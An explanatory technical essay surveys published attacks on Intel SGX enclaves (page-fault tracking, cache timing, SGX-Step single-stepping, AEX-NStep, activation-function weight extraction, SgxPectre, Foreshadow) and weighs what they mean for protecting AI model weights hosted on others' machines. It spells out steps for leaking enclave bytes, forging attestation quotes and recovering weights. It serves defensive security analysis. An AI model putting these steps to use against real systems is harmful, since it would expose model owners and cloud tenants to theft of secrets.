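# Attacks on Intel SGX and What They Say About Protecting AI Model Weights in Enclaves

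## What an SGX enclave promises and how it can leak

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a feature of some Intel processors that lets a program keep part of its code and data in an enclave, a region of memory closed to all other software on the machine, including the operating system. SGX arrived in 2015 with the Skylake generation of processors, according to Schwarz and Gruss in *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks*. Early uses included password vaults and copy protection for films. Cloud companies then saw a larger use. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021), by the Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, says that hardware owners would like to offer to run customers' software without the customers having to trust them with their data.

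A company that runs its frontier AI model on someone else's machines risks having the model's weights copied. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and the model's code can run the model. The host assures the company, roughly, that the weights arrive encrypted and that only an enclave ever decrypts them, so neither the host's staff nor an intruder with full control of the machine can copy them.

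In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas call the underlying problem secure remote computation and point out that nobody has solved it in its general form. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, covers only a limited family of computations and is impractically slow. SGX is faster because it decrypts the data inside the processor and relies on the hardware to keep everyone else from accessing it. If the hardware fails to do that, no mathematical guarantee protects the data.

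### From an empty enclave to a decrypted model

The operating system builds the enclave, even though SGX is designed to treat the operating system as hostile. It instructs the processor to copy the enclave's code and initial data, in 4-kilobyte pages, into a reserved range of memory that the processor closes to all outside access. Because the operating system supplies those pages, it can read them before they are copied, so they must not contain secrets. Intel's own account of the scheme, *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), starts from the constraint that enclave software ships without sensitive data and receives them only after the software is running.

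As pages are loaded into the enclave, the processor logs their contents, relative positions and security flags, and computes a SHA-256 hash of the log. This hash is the enclave's measurement (MRENCLAVE in Intel's manuals). Changing one byte of the code changes the measurement. A second register, MRSIGNER, holds a hash of the signer's public key. Intel (2016) warns in its developer guide for SGX that anyone can modify an enclave and sign the result with their own key, and neither value prevents the modified enclave from running. The remote party must therefore compare both values with the ones it expects before it sends the enclave anything.

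Two separate mechanisms, access checks and encryption, protect a running enclave's memory. Inside the processor chip, enclave data sits unencrypted in the caches, and access checks keep other software from reaching it. The data is encrypted only when it leaves the chip for the memory modules. Johnson and colleagues state explicitly that encryption does not separate one enclave from another, since a single key covers them all. An attacker who gets around the access checks inside the chip does not have to deal with the encryption.

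Attestation lets a remote party check, through a signed statement, what code is running and on what hardware. The process has a local and a remote half. In the local half, the enclave executes an instruction that produces a report containing the enclave's measurement, its signer, the version of the platform's trusted components, and a short field that the enclave's author can fill with any data. The processor adds an authentication code, computed with a key that only the processor and the receiving enclave on the same machine can obtain. The receiving enclave recomputes the code, and a match shows that the report came from an enclave on that machine.

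A remote server cannot do this check because it has no access to that key. Intel therefore supplies a quoting enclave, which verifies the local report and replaces its authentication code with a digital signature. The result, called a quote, is signed with the machine's attestation key, which the server can verify through Intel's infrastructure.

For the owner of the weights, the exchange runs as follows.

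1. The owner's server sends a fresh random number, so that the host cannot replay an old quote.
2. The enclave generates a new key pair and places a hash of the public key and of its answer to the challenge in the free field of its report. The quote then ties that public key to that enclave.
3. The server verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the build it expects, and checks that the enclave is not in debug mode, in which the host can inspect its memory at will. It also looks at the patch status of the platform, which Intel updates after a break through a process named TCB recovery.
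4. If everything matches, the server encrypts a secret with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

A natural arrangement is to keep the weights on the host's disk as one very large encrypted file and send the enclave only the file's key, which is 16 or 32 bytes long. This is convenient, but it gives an attacker a much smaller secret to steal than the model.

An enclave's contents vanish when it closes or the machine loses power, so SGX lets the enclave encrypt data and save it to disk. The encryption uses a sealing key, which the processor derives from its own secret and the enclave's identity. The enclave's author chooses whether that identity is the enclave's measurement or its signer. A key tied to the measurement works only for that exact build on that machine, while one tied to the signer also works for later versions from the same author. Tying the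 key to the signer makes upgrades easy but increases the exposure, because, as Intel's guide notes, an attacker who steals the author's signing key can write an enclave that opens the sealed data.

The owner of the weights never sees the machine, so the quote is the only evidence it has, and the quote can be trusted only if the attestation key stays secret. Someone who extracts that key from one processor can sign a quote for an ordinary program with no enclave around it, and the owner's server will send the file key to that program. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues showed that this danger is practical in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX. They built an emulator that uses leaked attestation keys to run enclaves on nearly any hardware, including Apple and AMD processors.

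### Who has to be trusted

SGX's threat model defines what an attacker may and may not control. Van Schaik and colleagues list as trusted the processor's hardware, its microcode (the updatable low-level code inside the chip, through which Intel delivers many fixes), and a few enclaves that Intel writes and signs, including the quoting enclave. They list as untrusted the operating system, the hypervisor that runs virtual machines, and the firmware that starts the computer. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

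The enclave's own code must also be trusted. Intel's guide advises developers to keep enclaves small, because a bug in any component can undo the security of the whole, but software that serves a large language model is not small. The processor also shields the enclave from devices attached to the system bus, just as it does from the operating system. Large models normally run on one such device, a graphics processor, which therefore lies outside the enclave and needs its own protection.

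SGX users must trust Intel to keep keys secure as well as to design the chip. According to Johnson and colleagues, Intel stores a copy of a root key that it fuses into each processor, and uses that copy to issue the certificates behind attestation. Servers with several processors generate further keys in the field, and Intel's registration service receives copies of those it needs for certification. An attacker inside Intel's key infrastructure could in principle certify false attestation keys without attacking any enclave.

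This model implies two kinds of attacker. A host attacker, such as a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator, fully controls the operating system or hypervisor but has no physical access to the machine. A physical attacker can open the case and attach equipment, and usually controls the host's software as well. Intel originally claimed that SGX protected against many physical attacks. According to an early Intel reference manual for SGX developers, someone who taps the memory or moves the memory modules to another computer will obtain only encrypted data.

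The host still controls much of how the enclave runs. The operating system decides when the enclave runs and when it is interrupted, which physical memory it occupies, and in what order outside software calls its functions. It also controls the tables that translate the enclave's memory addresses, and it can falsely report that it has saved a file to disk. SGX hides the contents of the enclave's registers during an interrupt, but it doesn't prevent the host from interrupting the enclave. This control matters when an attacker observes the enclave's effects on the rest of the machine instead of trying to read enclave memory directly.

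### Caches, side channels and discarded work

A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor chip that holds recently used data in blocks called cache lines, which are 64 bytes on Intel processors. Reading a value from the nearest cache takes a few processor cycles, while reading it from main memory can take hundreds. Any program can measure this difference, and an enclave shares its caches with everything else on the chip.

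An attacker can use this without reading the enclave's data. He fills part of the cache with his own data, lets the enclave run briefly, and then times how long his data takes to read back. If the read is slow, the enclave has pushed his data out, so it must have used an address that maps to that part of the cache. This is a side channel, meaning that information leaks through a by-product of a computation, such as timing, memory access or power use. How much an attacker can learn from the addresses depends on the program. *SGX-Timing* reports an attack on an enclave that encrypted data with AES, a standard cipher, using an old implementation whose memory accesses depend on the key. An attacker with administrator rights recovered the key in under 10 seconds, from 480 encrypted blocks on average. The implementation was already well known for this weakness, so the result is little evidence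 about well-written ciphers. It does show that the enclave added no protection against an administrator, even though SGX is designed to keep administrators out.

The remedy is constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses used depend on a secret. Much of the arithmetic in a neural network is already close to constant-time, because a dense matrix multiplication reads every weight in the same order whatever the weights are. An attacker who could see the enclave's memory accesses would therefore learn something about the shape of the model but little about the weights. The key that decrypts the weights is more exposed, unless the code that handles it is constant-time, as Intel's built-in AES instructions are designed to be.

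No such discipline protects against transient execution. To avoid waiting, a modern processor starts on later instructions before it has checked whether the earlier ones were allowed or whether the program would reach the later ones at all. If those later instructions should not have run, the processor discards their results, but it does not remove any data they moved into the cache.

For example, suppose a forbidden memory location holds the number 83. The attacker prepares a table of 256 entries, one for each possible value of a byte, each on its own cache line, and clears the table from the cache. His program then loads the forbidden byte and immediately uses the result as an index into the table. On a vulnerable processor, both loads start before the permission check on the first takes effect, so the second load brings entry 83 into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards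 both results, but entry 83 stays in the cache. The program gets an error, which the attacker has arranged for it to survive. He then times a read of each entry. Only entry 83 is fast, which tells him that the forbidden byte is 83.

Schwarz and Gruss distinguish side channels, which by themselves reveal information about the data, from transient execution attacks, which reveal the data itself and use a side channel as the last step to transmit it. Constant-time code does little to help when the value itself leaks. This matters greatly for the weights, because the regular access pattern that hid them from cache timing no longer protects them. Meltdown, the original attack of the type in the example, could read the operating system's memory but not an enclave's. Foreshadow followed in 2018 and could read enclave memory.

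A host attacker is also far better placed to use all these techniques than the attackers studied earlier. An intruder who rents a virtual machine next to the victim's must find the victim's data and contend with noise from other programs. The host attacker assigns the memory and can keep other programs from adding noise, while the enclave has only the privileges of an ordinary program. Schwarz and Gruss conclude that software that is safe from side channels elsewhere may be vulnerable inside SGX.

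Intel acknowledged this gap in its 2016 guide, writing that its processors aim to prevent software side channels only down to the size of a cache line, and that SGX "does nothing to improve this position." In a later edition, Intel wrote, "It is the enclave developer's responsibility to address side-channel attack concerns." For cache timing this division of labour is defensible, because developers can write constant-time code and Intel cannot write it for them. It works less well for transient execution. In guidance issued after the disclosure of Meltdown and of Spectre, a related family of attacks, Intel conceded that SGX applications were vulnerable until developers applied the mitigations, and it left one variant of Spectre to be fixed in software because microcode would not fix it. When the flaw is in how the processor handles a forbidden load, as in the example, developers have no comparable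 fix and must wait for Intel.

Costan and Devadas had reached a harsher conclusion early on, using only manuals and patents. They wrote that a security-conscious developer "cannot in good conscience rely on SGX for secure remote computation."

### SGX on client processors and on servers

The name SGX covers two rather different products. The first appeared in desktop and laptop processors and later in small single-processor servers. According to an Intel support note, its protected memory never exceeded 256 megabytes. That is enough for about 128 million weights at two bytes each, far too few for a frontier model. An enclave can be larger than the protected memory, but the operating system must then keep moving encrypted pages in and out, which slows the enclave considerably.

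Scalable SGX, the version on Intel's Xeon server processors since 2021, raised the limit to 512 gigabytes per processor, or one terabyte on a machine with two, which by the same arithmetic holds roughly 500 billion weights. Scalable SGX is the relevant product for anyone considering putting a large model in an enclave, and its security has to be judged separately from that of earlier SGX.

To make the protected memory larger, Intel used a simpler form of memory protection. Client SGX keeps a tree of check values over the protected memory, so that the processor notices if anyone alters the data or puts back an old copy. Each added level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, but the processor must fetch the check values along with the data, and Johnson and colleagues judged the overhead too high for servers. Scalable SGX omits the tree. They acknowledge that it offers no protection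 against a physical attacker who alters or replays memory, and that its encryption holds only against one who sees the encrypted data once, not while it changes. To keep out host attackers, Intel added other checks, including a marker stored with each line of memory that shows whether an enclave wrote it.

Many of the published attacks apply to only one of these products, or only to certain processor generations within one. Intel has since dropped SGX from its newer client processors. On servers, it now favors Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine and uses the same memory encryption as Scalable SGX.

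## What to record about each attack, with page-fault tracking as the first example

People may say SGX has been broken after very different attacks. In one, an administrator learns which pages of memory a program touched, which may not expose the model's weights. In another, someone with equipment attached to the memory extracts the machine's attestation key and can use it to obtain the weights' file key. Five questions help distinguish such cases.

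1. What did the attacker extract? The least serious result is an access pattern, a record of which addresses the enclave used. Data of the attacker's choice, such as one particular key, is worse, and the whole of the enclave's memory is worse still. A stolen attestation key also harms owners whose enclaves the attacker never touched.
2. What access did the attacker need? It may be an ordinary user process, control of the host, or physical access to the machine.
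3. Did the attack rely on the victim's code? If it exploits a habit of one program, the owner can rewrite the program. If it works on any enclave, the owner has to wait for Intel.
4. Which processors did it affect, and did they have every available fix? A result on an old desktop chip may not carry over to a current Xeon.
5. How did Intel respond, and what stayed open afterwards?

### Watching page faults

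The address tables the operating system controls also mark which 4-kilobyte pages a program may use. When a program touches a page marked unavailable, the processor stops the program and calls the operating system. This is called a page fault. Normally the operating system then fetches the missing page from disk and lets the program continue. SGX leaves that job to the operating system even for enclaves.

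*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015), published before SGX processors were available, showed how a hostile operating system can use this routine to spy on an enclave. The operating system marks chosen pages as unavailable and starts the enclave. At each fault, it records the page, makes that page available again, blocks the previous one and resumes the enclave. This produces a noise-free list of the pages the enclave used, in order, so a single run is often enough.

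SGX hides which part of the page was accessed, and one page can hold many functions, so the attackers study a copy of the program beforehand. They look for short sequences of pages, usually two or three, that occur only when the function of interest runs.

Xu and colleagues tried this on three common software libraries. FreeType draws text on the screen and follows a different path through its code for each letter, so the number of faults identifies the letter. They had it render *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, about 40,000 words, and recovered the file exactly in all ten runs. Hunspell checks spelling by looking words up in a table, and most words touch a distinctive set of pages. They recovered 89% of the book's words exactly, using a language model to settle ambiguous cases. The image library libjpeg takes a shortcut when a row or column of an 8-by-8 block is uniform, so counting faults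 showed how complicated each block was. This gave a recognisable outline of most pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

The tests ran on prototypes, among them Haven, a research system for running unmodified Windows programs inside enclaves. The font attack on Haven lengthened a job from 5 seconds to 19, and one image took 17 seconds to decode instead of a tenth of a second. Timings would differ on real SGX hardware, but the leak does not depend on them, because SGX by design leaves the page tables to the operating system and reports the page number of every fault.

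For page-fault tracking, the five questions have fairly clear answers. The attack extracts an access pattern, which reveals text only when the program's accesses depend on that text. It requires control of the host and a victim whose code the attacker knows. Patches don't stop it because it uses a documented part of the design rather than a defect. Intel left the defence to enclave developers, as it did for side channels in general.

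An enclave could try to detect the unusual number of faults, but *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) describes a variant that does not interrupt the enclave. The processor sets an "accessed" flag when a program uses a page, and the operating system reads and resets that flag at intervals.

### Caches and single steps

Page tracking can't show how many times a loop runs if the loop fits on one page and reads from only one other page, because the attacker sees only the first access to each. Cache attacks also reveal an access pattern and depend on the victim's code. They give finer detail, since a 64-byte cache line is one sixty-fourth of a page, but they are noisy. They do not strictly need host control, and the standard method was already eight years old when Intel made SGX public, according to *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023). Host control makes them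 much more effective, because the attacker can stop the enclave as often as he likes and inspect the cache each time.

SGX-Step, an open-source tool from 2017, interrupts an enclave after every instruction. Timing these interrupts should be nearly impossible, because resuming an enclave can take thousands of processor cycles, the exact number varies, and the next instruction may last less than one cycle. Constable and colleagues worked out why it succeeds. Before resuming the enclave, SGX-Step clears the "accessed" flag for the enclave's code, and the processor must then run a slow microcode routine to set it again. On an Intel Ice Lake processor, this lengthened the address lookup from about 27 cycles to about 666, giving the timer interrupt a much longer window in which to arrive. If the interrupt comes too early, the flag is still clear, so the attacker can discard that attempt and keep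 an exact count of the instructions executed.

An attacker can learn a lot from an exact count. Constable and colleagues list attacks that extracted complete keys from several popular cryptographic libraries, some from a single run. Another attack measured how long each interrupt took to arrive. *Frontal Attack* (2020) explains that some instructions take longer than others, so the delay lets the attacker guess which kind of instruction the enclave was executing.

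Constant-time cipher code does little to protect the key to a file of weights if other code in the enclave leaks it. In one case on the list, researchers recovered an AES key from an enclave that used Intel's constant-time AES instructions. The leak was in Intel's software kit for enclave developers, where a routine that checked text inputs took slightly more or less time depending on the data.

### Intel's reply, AEX-Notify

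Several research groups proposed defences against single-stepping, but none was widely adopted, according to *SEV-Step* (2023). Intel's answer was AEX-Notify, which Constable and colleagues, half of them Intel employees, designed and tested. AEX stands for asynchronous enclave exit, Intel's term for an interruption of an enclave. With AEX-Notify on, an interrupted enclave runs a small trusted routine before it resumes. The routine works out which memory the next instruction needs and loads it in advance, so the instruction finishes too quickly for the timer to interrupt it easily.

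Microcode updates can add AEX-Notify to many older processors, and a remote party can check through attestation that an enclave uses it. Linux has supported it since version 6.2, as Phoronix's *Intel SGX Async Exit Notification "AEX Notify" Lands In Linux 6.2* reported. But enclave authors must opt in, and its designers meant it to stop only precise single-stepping, so page tracking still works as before.

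Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) showed in *AEX-NStep* that precise single steps were not needed. They ran their own program on the same processor core as the enclave, using hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core. They also turned off the core's caches, which made the enclave 275 to 500 times slower. By measuring how much the two programs interfered with each other, they could usually tell whether an interrupt had landed in the protective routine or after it, which AEX-Notify was supposed to hide. They hit exactly one step 45% of the time for one kind of slow instruction, and never for the fastest kind.

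Averaging over many runs makes up for the missing precision when the secret stays the same. For secrets that change with each run, researchers timed the interrupt so that it landed only if the enclave took the longer of two branches. They used this method to leak a private signing key from an enclave with AEX-Notify on.

All the experiments ran on a Core i9-9900K, a desktop processor, so the figures may differ on a Xeon. The attack needs hyperthreading, which the host controls, so turning it off protects the owner of the weights only if the owner can verify the setting remotely. Dutly and colleagues still regard AEX-Notify as the best defence available, and note that researchers have also bypassed the different defence that Intel built into TDX.

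### Why constant-time code is the usual defence

If an enclave executes five instructions when a bit of its key is 1 and two when it is 0, an attacker can use page faults to find where this stretch of code begins and ends, count its instructions by single-stepping, and read off the key bit by bit. A constant-time version does the work of both branches every time and selects the right result by arithmetic, so the attacker's record is the same for every key.

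This defence works against page tracking, cache attacks and instruction counting, including methods nobody has published yet, as long as they reveal only addresses and counts. Weaker precautions tend to fail when attackers can observe execution in finer detail. For example, placing both branches on one page defeats simple page tracking but not SGX-Step.

Constant-time programming is difficult in practice, partly because a compiler may turn branch-free source code into machine code with branches, and the developer will not notice without inspecting it. Constable and colleagues concede that the technique is hard to apply at scale and has not spread much beyond cryptography. Machine-learning software is mostly written for speed.

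### What access patterns reveal about a neural network

Dense matrix products are so regular that page traces and instruction counts don't reveal the weights, and neither does cache timing. But a network also passes each neuron's weighted sum of inputs through an activation function, and common versions of these functions branch on the value they receive.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) recovered weights from an SGX enclave by counting instructions. The main target used the exponential function from Intel's enclave library. That function returns early when its input exceeds about 88.72, because the result would be too large to represent, and the early return takes fewer instructions. The attacker sends the network chosen inputs, counts instructions with SGX-Step, and narrows down the input at which the count changes. If a single hidden weight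 multiplies the input and the change comes at 3.2164, the weight must be 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58. A real neuron has several weights and a bias (an added constant), so the attacker finds as many such points as there are unknowns and solves the resulting linear equations.

Spielman and colleagues tested the attack on a network that predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. They recovered all 1,200 parameters of its first layer, which had 100 neurons. With about 20 queries per parameter, or 24,000 in total, the average error fell below 1%, although the worst estimates were still far off. Deeper layers were harder to recover. In a second small network, the first layer's outputs always lay between 0 and 1, which was too narrow a range to control the next layer freely, and the attack obtained only partial information about that next layer.

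This attack is not a way to steal a frontier model. The attacker needs to feed in arbitrary numbers, whereas a language model accepts tokens, or fragments of text, from a fixed list. The number of queries also grows with the size of the layer. By the same formula, one layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons would take about two billion queries. Spielman and colleagues left transformers, the design behind today's language models, to future work. Their experiment does show that weights can leak through side channels even though matrix products are regular.

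Whether a model leaks in this way depends on details that few developers check. Spielman and colleagues surveyed activation functions and found no leaking access patterns in the full version of TensorFlow, but PyTorch's sigmoid function leaked. PyTorch's softmax was safe only if the processor reported that it supported certain vector instructions. An enclave usually has to get that report from the host, and a hostile host can falsify it to force the leaky version. AEX-Notify would prevent the attacker from getting exact instruction counts, but some of the leak would remain visible through page faults. Even code without branches may leak, because some floating-point instructions take longer for certain values.

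Other kinds of models are more exposed because of their structure. A decision tree makes each prediction by following a chain of branches, and *TrEEStealer* (2026) is about stealing such trees through enclave side channels.

Large language models have two steps that obviously depend on the data. One is in the first layer, which looks up a row of numbers for each token in a large table. With 8,192 two-byte numbers, a row fills four pages, so an operating system that watches page faults could read the user's prompt, but not the weights, much as Xu and colleagues read words out of the spell checker.

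Many large models also contain experts, which are separate blocks of weights. A small router selects a few of them for each token. Each expert would span many pages, so the host could see which ones the router selected. An attacker who sent his own prompts and watched the selections could learn something about the router, but hardly anything about the much larger experts. He could also learn the number and size of the experts. Spielman and colleagues recount that cache attacks have already recovered the number of layers and the type of activation function in smaller networks. A developer may consider such details of a frontier model secret too.

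### The record

The table below has a column for each of the five questions and a row for each attack. "Fully patched" means the test machine had every fix Intel had released by then.

| Attack and year | What the attacker extracted (access pattern, chosen data, all memory, attestation key) | Access needed (user process, host control, physical) | Relied on the victim's code? | Processors affected; fully patched? | Intel's response; what stayed open |
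|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | | |

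## Foreshadow: reading enclave memory and stealing attestation keys (2018)

Page tracking and cache timing reveal only which addresses an enclave used. In *SgxPectre Attacks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed how to read what the enclave stores there. Their attack adapts Spectre, which exploits how a processor handles a jump whose destination isn't known yet. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps and starts executing there.

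The enclave and the software outside it share the records behind these predictions. An attacker can fill the records with misleading jumps, so that the processor briefly executes a piece of the enclave's code that should not run at that point. If this code reads a secret byte and uses it to choose a second address, the byte leaves a trace in the cache, as in the Meltdown example. The processor's access checks don't stop the read, because the code doing it belongs to the enclave.

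SgxPectre therefore works only if the enclave contains suitable pieces of code, called gadgets. In practice, this condition was easy to meet. Chen and colleagues found gadgets in most SGX runtimes, the support libraries that developers build into their enclaves. They also extracted sealing and attestation keys from Intel's own quoting enclave. Still, a developer could in theory find and remove the gadgets.

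Intel's microcode updates against Spectre limited how much outside software could influence branch predictions. But The Register's *Spectre haunts Intel's SGX defense* (2018) reported that a hostile administrator could revert the update and that the enclave could not reliably detect this. Intel also prepared a new version of its developer kit with protections against the attack, but developers had to rebuild their enclaves with it.

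### How Foreshadow avoids the dummy value

Later in 2018, *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues) presented an attack that needs no gadget in the enclave and no knowledge of its code. It builds on Meltdown, which had failed against enclaves because the processor returns a dummy byte, 255, instead of raising an error when outside software reads enclave memory. A Meltdown attacker would therefore find entry 255 of his table in the cache whatever the secret was.

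Some people took this to mean that enclaves were immune. In their conference slides, Van Bulck and colleagues quoted a February 2018 news article's statement that enclaves "remain protected and completely secure."

The processor substitutes the dummy value only at the end of a series of checks. Programs use virtual addresses, so the processor first consults the page tables to find where the data sits in physical memory. If the program is running in a virtual machine, a second set of tables translates the result again. The processor then checks whether the address belongs to an enclave and, if software outside the enclave requested the data, replaces the data with the dummy value.

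Each page-table entry has a "present" bit, which the operating system clears when it moves the page to disk. If the processor finds the bit cleared, it abandons the translation, skips the enclave check and raises a page fault. Intel calls this a terminal fault.

The flaw is that the processor still uses the physical address in the invalid entry to search the L1 cache, the smallest and fastest cache in each core. If the data is there, the processor passes it to the waiting instructions before the fault cancels them. In *Foreshadow-NG*, Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) suspect that Intel ran the cache lookup in parallel with the address translation to save time.

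To steal one byte, the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. He prepares a 256-slot table like the one in the Meltdown example, with the slots 4 kilobytes apart so that the processor's automatic fetching of nearby data does not blur the result.
2. He gets the secret into the L1 cache, for example by letting the enclave run until it uses the secret.
3. He clears the present bit for the secret's page. On Linux, an ordinary program can do this with mprotect, a system call that changes access rights to a page. He also flushes the table from the cache.
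4. His program reads the secret's address and uses the result to select a slot. Timing the slots then reveals the byte, as in Meltdown.

Another variant doesn't touch the present bit. The attacker creates his own enclave and maps one of the victim's pages into it. The processor detects that the page belongs to a different enclave and raises a fault, which the attacker can exploit in the same way.

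A blog post, *Attack Overview* (2019), describes an independent replication. A cached slot took about 50 cycles to read and an uncached one about 218, so the two were easy to tell apart. One run recovered 59 of 64 random bytes. The blogger often reached 100%, which the post gives as the original paper's success rate. This is one person's experiment, but occasional errors would matter little to someone stealing a key, because the key stays the same and the attacker can read it repeatedly and check that it decrypts what it should.

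The attack can be hard to get working. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that seemingly insignificant changes to the code that transmits the byte through the cache could make the attack succeed or fail.

### Bringing data into the L1 cache

In their experiments, Van Bulck and colleagues obtained enclave data only when it was already in the L1 cache. An attacker who can run the enclave has two ways to get it there. He can use SGX-Step to interrupt the enclave immediately after the instruction that handled the secret. The interrupt also makes the processor save the enclave's registers to enclave memory, where Foreshadow can read them. Or he can use hyperthreading to run his own program on the same core while the enclave is running, since his program and the enclave then share an L1 cache.

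A host attacker can read an enclave's memory without running the enclave. The operating system has special instructions for moving enclave pages to ordinary memory, in encrypted form, and back. Van Bulck and colleagues noticed that the instruction for bringing a page back leaves all 4,096 bytes of it unencrypted in the L1 cache. A hostile operating system can therefore move a page out and back in, read it with Foreshadow, and repeat this for every page to copy the whole enclave.

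No precaution in the enclave's code prevents this. Constant-time programming and removing gadgets don't help, and deleting a secret after use helps only if the attacker can't interrupt the enclave before the deletion. However, Foreshadow can only read enclave memory, not change it.

### From a sealing key to forged attestations

Van Bulck and colleagues tested the attack on enclaves that Intel had written. These were hard targets because experts had written them, nobody had found an obvious security flaw in them, and they erased sensitive data as soon as possible. But a newly derived key still had to stay in memory briefly before the code overwrote it. The slides show that Intel's key-derivation routine copies the key from a temporary buffer to its destination, then clears the buffer. SGX-Step can stop an enclave between those two operations.

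The quoting enclave stores the machine's attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key. Van Bulck and colleagues extracted the sealing key and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They then signed quotes for code running outside any enclave, and Intel's attestation service accepted the forged quotes.

Van Bulck and colleagues also forged local attestations. An attacker who reads the key an enclave uses to check local reports can produce valid reports for enclaves that don't exist. The researchers also extracted the key of Intel's launch enclave, which controls which other enclaves may start, and used it to launch enclaves without Intel's approval.

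An attacker with stolen sealing keys can also decrypt an enclave's stored file, change it and encrypt it again with a valid authentication code. The enclave will accept the altered file as its own.

An attacker with a forged quote can place himself between the remote party and the real enclave, even if he never reads the enclave's memory. He can then read and modify everything they exchange, including the file key for a model's weights.

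### Why one broken machine threatened all the others

If each machine signed its quotes with a key that identified it, any service that received the quotes could track the machine's owner. To avoid this, Intel used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each machine in a group has its own private key, but a single public key verifies all their signatures. The verifier learns that some machine in the group signed the quote, but not which one.

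This protects honest users, but it also protects an attacker with a stolen key. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from one old laptop could use it to impersonate a thousand cloud servers. The quotes would look the same as those from genuine machines in the group, and nothing in them would show that they all came from one key. Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the keys they extracted affected millions of devices. *SGXPECTRE*, a later version of the paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues, drew the same conclusion about keys stolen with their attack.

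Intel can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft. Foreshadow's discoverers say on their website that victims are unlikely to notice an attack. Foreshadow leaves no trace in ordinary log files. Installing a malicious driver might leave one, but an attacker with administrator rights can edit the log afterwards.

The danger depends on the form of SGX attestation. In the scheme that Johnson and colleagues describe for servers, Intel issues certificates based on a key specific to each processor, so a verifier can in principle accept only machines on a list it made in advance. If the verifier instead accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker still needs to break only one machine to forge attestations.

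### Attacks without control of the host

An attacker can run the basic version of Foreshadow without administrator rights. The process that contains the enclave can clear the present bit with mprotect, run the enclave and read whatever secrets it leaves in the L1 cache. But copying an enclave that isn't running requires control of the host, because only the operating system can use the instructions that move pages. Single-stepping also requires privileged access to the machine's interrupts and page tables.

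After receiving the researchers' reports, Intel discovered that the flaw extended beyond SGX and could expose any data in the L1 cache, whoever it belonged to. Weisse and colleagues call the two additional variants Foreshadow-NG.

In one of them, an ordinary program waits until the operating system clears the present bit for one of its own pages. The old page-table entry may still contain a physical address, and the program can then read the data at that address if it is in the L1 cache. The program can't choose the address, so what it reads depends largely on luck. Weisse and colleagues confirmed the effect on a Core i7-6820HQ, a laptop processor.

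The other variant is more dangerous in a cloud. A customer who rents a virtual machine controls its page tables and can write any physical address into them. If the customer also clears the present bit, the processor skips the second translation, which normally confines the virtual machine to its own memory. The processor then treats the customer's address as a real physical address and looks for the data at that address in the L1 cache. This lets the customer read data belonging to the hypervisor or to other customers on the same core.

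For the owner of the weights, this adds other tenants to the list of possible attackers. Even with an honest host, someone renting time on the same machine could steal secrets if its processor was unpatched.

### Intel's fixes

The KU Leuven team reported the flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018, and a second team that had found it independently reported it on 23 January. The findings became public on 14 August. Existing patches for Meltdown and Spectre did not stop the attack.

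Operating systems could partly protect ordinary programs by ensuring that invalid page-table entries never pointed to real data. This did not help SGX, where the operating system itself may be the attacker, so Intel had to protect enclaves with microcode. According to Weisse and colleagues, the update flushes the L1 cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave, whether the enclave finishes normally or is interrupted. It also flushes the cache after the operating system uses the instructions for moving enclave pages, which stops a host attacker from using them to copy an enclave without running it.

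The flush doesn't protect a running enclave, because the enclave's secrets must be in the cache while it runs. With hyperthreading on, another program on the same core shares that cache. Weisse and colleagues had demonstrated an attack from such a program before the update, but they had not yet repeated it with the update installed, so they did not know whether it still worked.

Intel leaves it to the remote party to decide whether to accept this risk, and quotes now show whether hyperthreading is on. The processor also derives different keys depending on the setting, so if a host passes attestation with hyperthreading off and then turns it on, the enclave can't open the data it sealed earlier.

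Turning hyperthreading off slows down the whole machine, not just the enclave. Intel advertised speed gains of up to 30% when it introduced the feature, though the actual gain depends on the program. Weisse and colleagues doubted that many consumers would turn it off on their home computers. An owner of valuable weights, however, can require this by contract and check the setting in every attestation quote.

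A microcode update can't make a stolen key secret again, so Intel combined the update with a TCB recovery, which gives patched machines new attestation keys and lets a remote party recognise unpatched machines. This only works if remote parties reject the unpatched machines, and van Schaik and colleagues found that the film player PowerDVD still trusted them.

Intel also changed the hardware. WordDisk, a mirror of Wikipedia, quotes Intel's announcement that the changes would begin with Cascade Lake, then the next generation of Xeon server processors, and with new client processors due later in 2018. Scalable SGX came after these changes, so the servers that could hold a large model today should not have this flaw.

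Van Bulck and colleagues described Foreshadow as an implementation bug that does not undermine SGX's architecture, in a passage of their paper quoted by Anjuna, a company that sells software for running programs in enclaves. The hardware fix supports calling it an implementation bug. But the architecture made the bug much more damaging than it needed to be, because SGX leaves the page tables under the attacker's control and its attestation can't be trusted if a single enclave leaks a key. In their talk, the researchers advised designers to avoid such single points of failure.

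Flushing the L1 cache also left enclave data accessible elsewhere in the processor, and the *SGAxe* attack later extracted the quoting enclave's sealing key in a different way.

### Entries for the record

| Attack and year | What the attacker extracted | Access needed | Relied on the victim's code? | Processors affected; fully patched? | Intel's response; what stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
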